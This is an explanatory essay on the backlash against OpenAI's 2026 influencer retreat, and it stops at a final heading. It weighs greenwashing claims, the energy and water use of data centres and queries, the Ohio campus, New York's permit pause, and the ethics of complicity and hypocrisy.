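The broad definition makes the charge more plausible but harder to prove. In *Can Evoking Nature in Advertising Mislead Consumers?*, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell (2015) found that natural imagery improved a brand's environmental image among people who knew little about environmental issues, even without an explicit claim. Giving those people a figure for the product's environmental performance didn't correct the impression, but a traffic-light label did. The retreat could have misled some viewers in the same way, but nobody has surveyed them. Many commenters had the opposite reaction,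 and the bees made them think of data centres.

If the broad definition covered every pleasant photograph of a company outdoors, a bank that held its annual meeting on a farm would be guilty of greenwashing. The critics' best answer is that context matters, because few people worry about how much water a bank uses. Meredith Lynch's complaint that OpenAI was trying to "sanitize" its technology is about the company's whole reputation, so it could be fair even if no viewer formed a false belief about the environment.

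### How much electricity and water data centres use

Data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi and colleagues at the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The report projected that the share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

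The range is wide partly because companies publish little about individual sites, so the researchers had to work from server shipments and assumptions about how heavily the machines are used. Their total also includes computers that handle bank payments, email and streamed films. Servers with the specialised chips used for AI accounted for a little over 40 terawatt-hours, less than a quarter of the total.

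The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. That report and the one that put the American share at 4.4% both came out before companies announced many of the largest projects, so the American share at the end of 2026 is probably well above 4.4%.

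Water use is harder to summarise because the total depends on what one counts, so critics can quote a much larger figure than defenders do and both can be right. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is less than American public water systems draw in half a day. Generating the electricity for those data centres consumed about another 800 billion litres, twelve times the on-site amount, although this includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

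Neither national total is of much use for judging the effect on a town that is short of water. A data centre that evaporates a few million litres a day may use a small share of a large city's supply but seriously strain a small town's.

### Electricity bills

The best evidence that data centres raise other people's bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Ohio, and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in future years, and customers bear the cost. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated three of these auctions without the demand from data centres, and attributed about $23 billion, nearly half of the total cost, to that demand. Divided among the region's 67 million people over three years, that would be about $115 per person a year, though businesses pay part of it.

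The monitor's calculation includes data centres not yet built, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. It also covers only one part of the bill. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices* (2025), Wiser and colleagues, also at Lawrence Berkeley, found that retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand had grown fastest between 2019 and 2024, since more customers were sharing the cost of the same wires.

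These findings are compatible. A new customer lowers everyone's bills if the grid has capacity to spare, and raises them if the grid needs new power stations and lines that the customer doesn't fully pay for. The second situation has become more common as data centres have grown.

### What a single query uses

Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and about a third of a millilitre of water. Google published a similar figure for its Gemini chatbot that August and described how it had measured it. Among outside researchers, Epoch AI produced an estimate close to the companies' figures, but a group at the University of Rhode Island estimated that a medium-length answer from GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, used more than 50 times as much electricity as Altman's average.

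| Who produced the figure | What it describes | Electricity | Water | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 ml | The method, and what counts as a query |
| Google, August 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | Training, pictures and video, and water used at power stations |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Typical query to GPT-4o | About 0.3 Wh | No figure | Training, and long or complicated requests |
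| University of Rhode Island, August 2025 | Medium-length GPT-5 answer | About 18 Wh | No figure | Direct measurements, since the group had to infer the hardware |

Google's figure is the best documented, and it includes cooling and idle machines. But it is a median, so it represents an ordinary prompt, and a few very demanding requests can use much of the electricity without changing the median.

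All four figures are also more than a year old and describe chatbots that answer questions. ChatGPT Work may read a folder of files and make several attempts at a presentation, which could take hundreds of times as much computing as a short answer. No one has published a figure for ChatGPT Work, the product OpenAI was promoting at the retreat.

### A year of queries, a flight and a data centre

An influencer who sends ChatGPT 100 text queries every day would use about 12.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, at Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query. American power stations emit on average about 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so a year of her queries would cause about 4.6 kilograms of emissions. They would also use about 12 litres of water.

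A return flight between Los Angeles and New York emits roughly 500 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each economy passenger. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

| Activity | Electricity in a year | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries a day at 0.34 Wh | 12.4 kWh | 4.6 kg |
| 100 queries a day at 18 Wh | 657 kWh | 243 kg |
| One return flight, Los Angeles to New York | Burns jet fuel | About 500 kg |
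| One-gigawatt data centre at full power | 8.76 billion kWh | 3.2 million tonnes |

By Altman's figure, the flight produces as many emissions as more than a century of heavy ChatGPT use. A guest who flew in from California would have caused far more emissions by travelling to the retreat than by using ChatGPT to write about it. Even by the Rhode Island figure, a year of her queries would produce about half the emissions of the flight. Telling her to stop asking a chatbot for captions for the sake of the environment is poor advice.

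The data centre, however, emits as much as 6.5 million of those flights. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, it could supply about 700 million people sending 100 queries a day each, which is far more capacity than short text questions need. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At the same figure, those prompts would require an average of only 35 megawatts, less than 4% of the output of a one-gigawatt power station.

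OpenAI is nevertheless arranging to lease about eight gigawatts of capacity in Ohio alone. Most of that must be for something other than the short text queries of 2025. It could be used to train new models, generate video, run agents that work for hours, or serve many more users. Defenders who cite 0.34 watt-hours per query are describing one person's energy use, while the critics were asking about the industry's plans. Both figures may be correct, but citing one doesn't answer the other side's argument.

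### The Ohio project

Critics held a data-centre deal in Ohio against OpenAI, but the company had not yet signed it when the guests were posting from Wildflower Farms. OpenAI announced the agreement about two weeks later, on 17 August. The company will take about eight gigawatts of computing capacity at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, southern Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy, backed by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will build and own the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years.

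The $500 billion construction cost is a press estimate. In June, The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the campus could cost at least that much at current prices for chips, labour and power. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* notes that the companies have not released a cost, and cites a New York Times report that gives the same figure as a possible maximum. OpenAI's rent begins only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus, so OpenAI will not pay that sum up front. The chipmaker Nvidia is to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide guarantees of up to $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* (2026).

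*Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reported that SB Energy told US regulators it had contracts for 17 buildings with a capacity of 8,024 megawatts. At full power, the computers would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. That is 40% of what all American data centres used in 2023.

Much of the power will come from natural gas. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than nine gigawatts of gas-fired generation and over $4 billion on transmission lines, according to Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026). If efficient gas plants supplied all 70 terawatt-hours, they would emit about 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 2% of the emissions of all US power stations. This is an upper estimate for the computers, since they won't run at full power all the time, but it leaves out methane that leaks from wells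 and pipelines.

In March, politicians and executives presented the campus as a new use for a former uranium enrichment plant, where radioactive contamination is still being cleaned up. Reusing such a site would spare other land. But SB Energy now expects to put most of the buildings on private land nearby, and it has applied for permission to fill in streams and wetlands there.

Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that by mid-November the company had cut the area in its permit application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. According to a federal document, it did so to avoid a cultural site, and the change delayed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. SB Energy gave other reasons too, including wanting to keep the site in one piece, and said it still planned ten gigawatts in the county. It was beginning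 to level a limited area and expected to start building the first 800-megawatt phase before the end of the year. That phase should begin operating in 2028, and OpenAI expects the whole campus to take until 2032.

As of early December 2026, the project has a tenant, but it still lacks some of its permits and none of its data centres is running. When Sataua and others cited the Ohio deal in the week after the retreat, they were describing a plan. The plan was still relevant, because people can influence a data centre far more easily before construction than afterwards.

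### What the industry says in reply

#### Clean power

Technology companies are among the world's largest buyers of wind and solar power, and some have signed contracts for nuclear power. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania so that its owner would restart it. These contracts can pay for clean power stations that nobody would otherwise build or reopen.

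They can also make a company's electricity look cleaner than the supply it actually uses. A company may buy as much solar power over a year as its data centres consume, but the data centres also run at night. Google factors its clean-energy contracts into its figure of 0.03 grams of emissions per prompt. The figure would be roughly three times as high if Google used the average emissions of the grids that supply it.

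This reply is of little use to OpenAI in Ohio, because the company acknowledges in its own announcement that the later phases will need new power stations, including gas-fired ones. In the same announcement, it promises annual reports on energy and water use but does not mention carbon emissions.

#### Efficiency

Google reported that the electricity used by its median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, thanks to better software, models and chips. This is the best argument against assuming that every new user will need as much electricity as the last. But Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, and the energy savings so far have not kept up with the growth in use.

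Saving one resource can also increase the use of another. OpenAI says the Ohio data centres will recirculate their cooling water and cool it with air, so once the system is full they will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. Cooling towers would use far more because they evaporate water continuously. But air cooling usually takes more electricity, and generating it in gas plants may also require water. If the plants used cooling towers, generating 70 terawatt-hours a year would consume about 50 billion litres of water, not far below the on-site use of all US data centres in 2023.

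The office-building comparison is a better subject for a charge of greenwashing than the honey jars, because it is a specific environmental claim by the company. It appears to describe the planned cooling system fairly, and would mislead only someone who thought it also covered the power stations. OpenAI has promised to publish the project's expected water use once the design is final.

#### Local costs and revenue

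OpenAI promises that SB Energy, not other customers, will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and transmission lines that the project needs. This addresses one of the main fears about bills, but prices in PJM's auctions could still rise if the data centres start drawing power before the new plants are ready. Gas could also become more expensive for other users.

OpenAI also expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, and to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes over its life. It has pledged $40 million for community grants, in addition to $40 million from SB Energy.

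County officials are asking for more. On 18 November they published draft terms for public comment, under which SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion to schools and other local bodies (Pike County, 2026). In return, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. SB Energy would owe the full sum only if it completed all 17 buildings. Only $120 million would be due whether or not any building was operating.

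Whether this is a good deal depends on how much the exemption reduces tax revenue. Still, the sum is large for a county of about 27,000 people, at about $55,000 per person over the period. Local schools would receive much of the revenue, but the carbon dioxide affects people everywhere.

### New York's moratorium

The retreat took place less than three weeks after New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July. She said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC11as *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

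The order sets no end date, although news reports usually call the pause a one-year moratorium. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the pause lasts until the state finishes a review of the industry's environmental effects, which Hochul has said should take about a year. The review must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

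The pause applies to data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more and need certain permits from the state's environmental department. It exempts those used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research, along with any whose application the department accepted as complete before 14 July. Local governments can still issue their own permits. The order doesn't close any of the more than 130 data centres already operating in the state.

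New York had not attracted the largest data centres before the order, so the pause has stopped less construction than the word "moratorium" suggests. But by May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. They requested more than eight gigawatts of that in 2025, about as much as OpenAI plans to lease in Ohio.

Business groups warned that the order could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, 2026). Supporters of tighter rules also objected, preferring a bill that the legislature had passed in June. The bill would stop new permits for a year for data centres above 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and require public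 hearings.

Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached her desk when its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally on 2 December. Many environmental advocates and residents of upstate New York want Hochul to sign it. Until she decides, developers can't be sure that a 40-megawatt data centre designed to avoid her order will also fall outside the bill.

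## Whether attendees share responsibility for what OpenAI does

None of the guests at Wildflower Farms planned a data centre or signed a contract with the Pentagon. So even if OpenAI harms the environment, critics need a further argument to show that a career adviser who stayed at a resort at the company's expense shares responsibility for that harm. Many commenters called the guests sellouts without making that argument.

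### What "selling out" could mean

Critics used the phrase to accuse the guests of at least three things: betraying followers who trusted them, profiting from harm to other people, and lending respectability to a company that doesn't deserve it. A guest could be guilty of one without being guilty of the others.

The charge of betrayal came mostly from followers. According to SAN, followers of several guests felt that the trip undermined career and technology advice they had treated as independent. Carmen Vicente, an influencer who posts as @carmscrolls, had recently described what she calls the "influencer cliff". Influencers need to grow, and as they do, companies make them better offers. But more people may then feel let down when an influencer accepts one, so some influencers end up apologising to their fans. She was talking about influencers' careers in general, and SAN did not report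 that she applied the idea to OpenAI's guests.

The influencer cliff explains why followers get angry, but not whether their anger is justified, since people can feel betrayed by someone who never promised them anything. The charge of betrayal is stronger against career advisers such as Grace McCarrick than against guests whose accounts exist to recommend AI tools, though a guest who plainly told followers about the free stay has answered much of it.

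Meredith Lynch said the guests were cashing Sam Altman's checks at the expense of communities near data centres. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paid the guests, but a free stay is also a benefit. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political philosopher Daniel Butt argued that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice they benefited from, even if they did nothing to cause it. A guest who accepted that view could give the value of her stay to a community group in southern Ohio, much as Platformer's reporter donated $200 after his dinner with OpenAI. However, the argument applies only if the benefit came from the injustice. None of the Ohio data centres was running or under construction when the guests arrived, so that project can't have paid for their cabins.

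Charlee Remitz also thought it unethical to take perks from an AI company, and she complained that she had spent June campaigning unpaid for restrictions on data centres while other influencers accepted OpenAI's hospitality. Her complaint resembles a striker's anger at someone who crosses a picket line. There was an organised boycott of ChatGPT by then. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported in June that the QuitGPT campaign was claiming 700,000 pledges to cancel the service, amid anger at the OpenAI president's donations to a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. But McCarrick and Megan Lieu both support AI and had never joined Remitz's side, so they didn't desert it, though she can reasonably think they chose the wrong one.

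Lynch made the charge about respectability as well, when she called the retreat a propaganda trip meant to sanitise an unpopular technology. The closest precedent is Shein's 2023 tour of factories in Guangzhou for fashion influencers. SAN reported that commenters said Shein had shown those guests a sanitised version of its working practices, and at least one influencer ended her relationship with the company afterwards. Those influencers were vouching for the factory conditions that were in dispute. OpenAI's guests toured no data centre and are not known to have vouched for the company's use of water. They made OpenAI look pleasant, which is weaker support.

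### The Defense Department contract

Some commenters held OpenAI's military work against the guests. In June 2025, the US Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of AI systems for both combat and administration. A month later it announced contracts with the same maximum value for Anthropic, Google and xAI, so OpenAI's contract does little to distinguish it from its competitors.

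A second agreement caused more anger. Futurism's *Sam Altman Confronted At Oscars Party Over Pentagon Deal* describes the outrage when OpenAI announced in late February 2026 that it would deploy its systems across the military. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted access to its AI, despite threats from the Trump administration. About a day after Altman's announcement, the United States began airstrikes on Iran that killed the country's supreme leader and, by the time of the article, more than 1,000 civilians. The timing isn't evidence that OpenAI's systems played any part in the strikes. Altman said that the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept people responsible for the use of force.

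News reports about the retreat mention only the $200 million contract. Some commenters may actually have been angry about the February agreement, which is a better reason to single out OpenAI.

### An account of complicity

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, contains one of the more detailed accounts of complicity. Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a political philosopher. One of their main cases is the refugee camps set up in eastern Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. People who had carried out the genocide controlled the camps and took a share of the aid, so the agencies that fed the refugees also helped the killers.

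Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributes to it, and how responsible the accomplice is for contributing. That responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to something wrong. They also consider whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In outline, their formula is:

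> Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but because its first part multiplies three factors, a tiny contribution to a terrible wrong may deserve no more blame than a large contribution to a minor one. If someone contributes nothing and doesn't share the purpose, the total is zero. Lepora and Goodin have a separate term, "consorting", for merely keeping company with wrongdoers. They also think complicity can be justified on balance, so a doctor who stayed in the camps may have been complicit and still have been right to stay.

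The table applies these ideas to three things that an influencer might do.

| | Using ChatGPT | Accepting the trip | Promoting ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | One person's custom and demand for computing | Little, since OpenAI bears the cost | The custom of everyone she persuades |
| Knowledge | Often slight | She knows who is paying and can guess why | She knows the post may bring in customers |
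| Purpose | To get her own work done | To learn, relax or meet people | To get others to use the product |

The case against ordinary use is the weakest, but people have made it. DoNews' *AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026), a Chinese article on the hostility towards American influencers who work with AI companies, reported in September that followers were criticising some influencers just for using ChatGPT at work, without sponsorship.

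Under this account, a guest who attended the classes and dinners but posted nothing looks like someone consorting with OpenAI, since the guest would have cost the company perhaps $10,000, if Andrew Yeung's estimate is right, and given it almost nothing in return. But companies arrange brand trips because they hope for posts, and a guest who sets out intending to publish has already begun to help with the promotion.

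Promotion involves the most complicity, but how much depends on which wrong the critic has in mind. A guest who attracts users to ChatGPT Work adds to the demand for data centres. Her connection to the military contract is much weaker. The Pentagon doesn't choose suppliers based on TikTok posts, so she contributes only to the general finances and reputation of a company that also sells to the military. The environmental complaint is therefore the better reason for calling the guests complicit, though military use, if it is wrong, may be the more serious wrong.

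McCarrick's main defence about what she knew was that she "genuinely had no idea that people were this anti-AI", as she wrote on LinkedIn. This is a weak excuse for someone who gives advice about work and AI, particularly so soon after New York's pause on permits for large data centres. But knowing that people object to something is different from knowing that it is wrong, and McCarrick has now heard the objections and rejects them. "My morals are not compromised," she said in a video that Marketing-Interactive quoted. She and her critics mostly disagree about how bad OpenAI's conduct is.

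Sharing a goal with OpenAI adds little to the guests' blame. Those who promoted ChatGPT Work presumably wanted people to use it, but none is known to have wanted higher electricity bills or more civilian deaths. The environmental harm is a side effect of OpenAI's business, and the company doesn't aim at it either.

If the critics are right about data centres, the guests who promoted the product bear a small share of the responsibility for the damage. Any useful lessons for their followers would count in the guests' favour, though OpenAI offers much of the same teaching outside the retreat. None of this comes close to justifying Lynch's description of their participation as "deeply disgusting".

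### The hypocrisy reply

McCarrick answered her critics by pointing to their own lives. Every one of the commenters was on a smartphone, she wrote, most were wearing clothes from factories "with poor working conditions if not child labor", and most used Amazon. Set out in full, her argument needs something like these steps:

1. The critics buy from companies that behave at least as badly as OpenAI.
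2. Buying from such a company is at least as serious as what the guests did.
3. People shouldn't blame others for conduct no worse than their own.
4. So the critics shouldn't blame the guests.

The first premise is plausibly true of many of the commenters, although McCarrick couldn't know where strangers buy their clothes. Someone could argue that OpenAI's conduct is worse than a clothing factory's, but that would be hard to show if the factory uses child labour.

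The second premise is the weak one because it treats using a product and promoting it as equivalent. A woman who orders batteries from Amazon makes one purchase, while an influencer who recommends a product to 100,000 followers may cause many, and she draws on her followers' trust to do so. She can also refuse more easily, since she would miss only a resort stay, whereas living without a smartphone makes it hard to hold many jobs or use a bank. A better comparison would be someone who accepted a free holiday from Amazon and posted cheerful videos about it.

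Some of the critics may fail that stricter test. Lynch and Remitz are influencers themselves, so whether they pass depends on which sponsors they have accepted, which the news coverage did not examine. Remitz had at least spent a month working for the restrictions she believes in, so the charge of inconsistency does not fit her well.

Philosophers have defended versions of the third premise. R. Jay Wallace argued in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that hypocrites treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's, which violates the equality that morality depends on. His argument is about who may blame others, which philosophers call standing, and it has no bearing on whether the accusation is true. A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. Even if every critic of the retreat were a hypocrite, the guests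 could still have done something wrong.

Lieu gave a shorter version of this argument when a commenter remarked sarcastically on how popular AI and data centres were. She replied that people who hate data centres shouldn't use TikTok, "Or any app for that matter." She was right that TikTok depends on data centres, and AI accounted for less than a quarter of the electricity that American data centres used in 2023. But she assumed that anyone who objects to an industry must give up everything it makes. Someone who drives to work can consistently oppose a new motorway. Many critics of data centres want limits on new ones, not an end to the internet, and people have to use TikTok to reply to a video there.

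Her reasoning would also rule out too much criticism. If people could criticise only industries they had stopped using, hardly anyone could criticise electricity companies, banks or supermarkets.

Some critics used the same tactic against the guests. Commenters on McCarrick's recap video pointed out that she had left a tap running while filming it. This may have been embarrassing in an argument about water, but it is no more relevant to the merits of AI than the commenters' phones.

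The hypocrisy reply works better as an appeal for proportion. Most people don't find ordinary shoppers disgusting, even those who know roughly how factories treat the workers who made their clothes. A critic who accepts this can still think promoting OpenAI is worse than shopping, but she needs to explain why it is so much worse.

### Whether one influencer makes a difference

A guest could also reply that her posts had no effect, because OpenAI would have built the same data centres and signed the same contracts if she had stayed at home. None of the guests quoted in the press said this, but it is an obvious defence, and philosophers have debated arguments like it for decades.

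Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) is the best-known answer. Imagine a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises. One customer in 25 triggers a new order, however, and so causes the raising of 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold that day faces a 1-in-25 chance of being responsible for 25 chickens. On average, then, buying a chicken adds one chicken:

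> 1/25 × 25 = 1

The same reasoning applies to data centres. The first phase planned in Ohio has a capacity of 800 megawatts. Suppose OpenAI adds a phase of that size for every 800 million regular users, or one watt per user. An influencer who attracts one more user will almost certainly not trigger a new phase, but her expected effect is still one watt of added capacity.

DoNews reported that the cabin video by the guest who posts as @nat.lucyy had fewer than 15,000 views early in the controversy. If one viewer in a thousand became a regular user as a result, at one watt each, that would be about 15 people and 15 watts. Over a year, on average American electricity, this would emit about 49 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly a tenth of the emissions from a return flight between Los Angeles and New York. The one-in-a-thousand rate and the one-watt figure are invented, and the real numbers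 could be ten times higher or lower. But the example shows that Kagan's argument defeats the claim that a post makes no difference and also suggests that the difference is modest.

#### Objections to Kagan

Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that real supply chains have a lot of slack. Shops throw food away and producers plan months ahead, so a single purchase may have far less than its proportionate chance of changing anything. Economists can sometimes measure this slack. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Norwood and Lusk estimated that when someone gives up a pound of chicken, total consumption falls by about 0.76 pounds, because the price drops slightly and others eat more. That is less than Kagan's full pound but well above zero.

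There is no such estimate for AI. OpenAI signs 20-year leases based on forecasts and competition with other companies, so a few extra users in August 2026 may have had very little influence on its plans. The guests therefore have a stronger case than a shopper does for saying that their actions made no difference.

Julia Nefsky raised a deeper objection in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Kagan's argument assumes that there is a point at which one more act makes the outcome worse, and she argued that some collective harms have no such point. She discussed cases like Derek Parfit's famous example, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases a victim's pain by too little to notice. Together they cause agony, but perhaps no single press makes the victim feel any worse.

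A thousand posts about beekeeping might make a distrusted company respectable, even though no single post would. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argued that an act can help bring about an outcome even when it makes no difference on its own, as long as the outcome isn't already settled and could fail to happen because too few people act that way. This may apply to OpenAI's public standing, which was unsettled in August 2026. If Nefsky is right, the reply that one attendee makes no difference is weaker against Lynch's charge about respectability than against her charge about communities beside data centres.

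#### If someone else would have gone

A guest might say instead that OpenAI would have invited someone else if she had declined. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the research, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that the likelihood of a replacement doesn't settle what George should do, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves.

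This helps the critics less than it might seem to, because George would betray his convictions by taking work he hates, while McCarrick likes AI and would not be betraying hers. For someone with her views, it is fair to consider what a replacement would post, which would probably not be much different.

OpenAI is less certain to find replacements when many people refuse to attend. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had trouble filling the cabins. Customers have shown that refusing in large numbers can have an effect. In the backlash against the February military agreement, Claude replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, according to Futurism. If all 700,000 people counted by the QuitGPT campaign had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month. The actual loss must have been smaller, because many ChatGPT users pay nothing and not everyone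 who pledges to cancel does so.

### How the blame fell

If a guest is responsible for her small part in OpenAI's publicity, a commenter is also responsible for a small part in the pile-on against the guests. One sarcastic comment about friendship bracelets does a guest no harm, and its writer may reasonably think it funny, but hundreds of them can make someone delete her holiday pictures. Cripps wrote that two videos criticising the retreat drew more than 500,000 views between them, while the guests' own posts had views in the low thousands.

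Taylor Lorenz was among the first journalists to describe it as one, in a post on X that 凤凰网科技 relayed. She is not an obvious ally of AI companies, having exposed the Build American AI campaign. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, called her the leading journalist on influencers and politics. But her reported remark describes what was happening, and how much of the criticism she thought the guests deserved is unclear from the report.

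The critics also treated similar conduct differently. Anthropic's dinner and Microsoft's Super Bowl trip attracted far less anger, although both companies depend on large data centres. The Week reported that Lynch was more tolerant of a dinner for Claude. Her position is consistent if she objects to beautiful pictures that make AI look harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with her complaint about communities near data centres, since a plain dinner promotes the same industry. Anthropic differs from OpenAI in refusing the military unrestricted access, but this does not explain the mild response to Microsoft, which has sold technology to the military for years. The gap narrowed later in August, when DoNews reported boycotts of influencers who worked with Claude or with Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance.

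#### Men and women

McCarrick and Cripps contradict each other about whether most of the guests were men or women. McCarrick's claim that women received most of the criticism has some support, since most of the hostile comments reporters quoted were about posts by women, including McCarrick, Lieu and Marisa Chentakul. But reporters chose those examples, and a commenter also called Berkovits a "loser sellout".

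Sexism is one possible explanation. Another is that the women had different audiences. Cripps cited Pew Research Center findings that women viewed AI more negatively than men did, and suggested that the female guests' followers were mostly women. In that case, the guests with the most sceptical audiences would get the angriest comments even if nobody was prejudiced. Subject matter could have a similar effect, because people who follow Berkovits for AI tools are unlikely to object to posts about them.

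General research on online abuse doesn't show which of these explanations is right. In Pew's 2021 survey of American adults, slightly more men than women had experienced some form of online harassment (43% compared with 38%), but women were about three times as likely to have experienced sexual harassment online. A proper test would compare the comments, including any the guests deleted, on similar posts by male and female guests with similar followings, but nobody has published one.

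#### Black influencers

In the same few days, TheGrio, a news outlet for Black Americans, reported that an OpenAI event with Black influencers had raised questions about representation and responsibility. This may have been the retreat, but that is unconfirmed. PULSE's *Influencers draw backlash for attending OpenAI’s first luxury trip* (2026) grouped TheGrio's headline with coverage of the Wildflower Farms resort. PULSE generates its summaries automatically from headlines, so the grouping shows only that its software classed them as similar. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions the resort in connection with TheGrio's story. The main news reports on the retreat don't discuss the guests' race, so there is no sound basis for saying whether Black guests were blamed more or less than others.

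## Whether the retreat harmed OpenAI or the influencers

Within two weeks of the retreat, Axios wrote that it had backfired, and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had spent a weekend worsening an image problem it already had. The retreat backfired only if it left OpenAI or its guests worse off than if nobody had gone; it may simply have failed to help. The Week put "backfires" in its headline, but wrote in the article only that OpenAI had probably lost any hope of improving its reputation this way.

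Each kind of harm would leave different evidence:

| Possible harm | What would show it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| People stop using ChatGPT | A fall in use that nothing else explains | OpenAI's own totals, which rose |
| People think worse of OpenAI | The same survey question about OpenAI, before and after | Polls about AI in general |
| Guests lose followers | Several months of follower counts, compared with those of similar influencers | One set of counts, from early August |
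| Guests lose sponsors | Cancelled contracts or lower fees | No reported cases |

The articles that called the retreat a failure relied on views, comments and the opinions of people who work in marketing. None of them measured harm to OpenAI or the influencers.

### Views and comments

The most specific evidence is Cripps's count of more than 500,000 views for two critical clips, compared with low thousands for the guests' posts. She did not name the clips or explain how she had counted. She also seems to have compared two of the most successful critical videos with ordinary posts by guests, which would exaggerate the difference. Her site runs a directory of marketing agencies and recommends it at the end of the article, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need better advice.

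The critics' clips averaged at least 250,000 views, while the only guest video whose view count another outlet reported had fewer than 15,000. More people probably heard about the retreat from its critics than from its guests. That is a poor result for a publicity event, but it doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds. Many people who watched Meredith Lynch attack OpenAI may have already disliked the company.

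Sataua reported that Andrew Yeung called the retreat a "comms disaster" because OpenAI had alienated the audience it needs to win over. The retreat did get bad press, but Sataua's article has no data on whether it alienated people who were open to persuasion.

Hostile comments also can't show whether the retreat did harm, because people who comment are a small and unusual part of an audience. Suppose 10,000 people watch a guest's video and 2,000 of them dislike it. If one in 50 of the viewers who dislike it comments, but only one in 1,000 of the others does, the video gets 40 hostile comments and 8 friendly ones. About 83% of the comments are then hostile, although 80% of the viewers had no objection.

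Professional polls can go wrong in the same way when people choose whether to take part. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In an online poll that anyone could sign up for, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

Social media also distorts how large the backlash appears. Sam Ogborn, a marketing strategist and influencer, told Axios that the more anti-AI someone becomes, the more anti-AI content they will see. Some of the angriest commenters may therefore have been strangers who had never followed the influencers they criticized. Reporters then quoted the harshest comments. Deleted comments, on the other hand, make the backlash look smaller than it was.

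### ChatGPT's users after August

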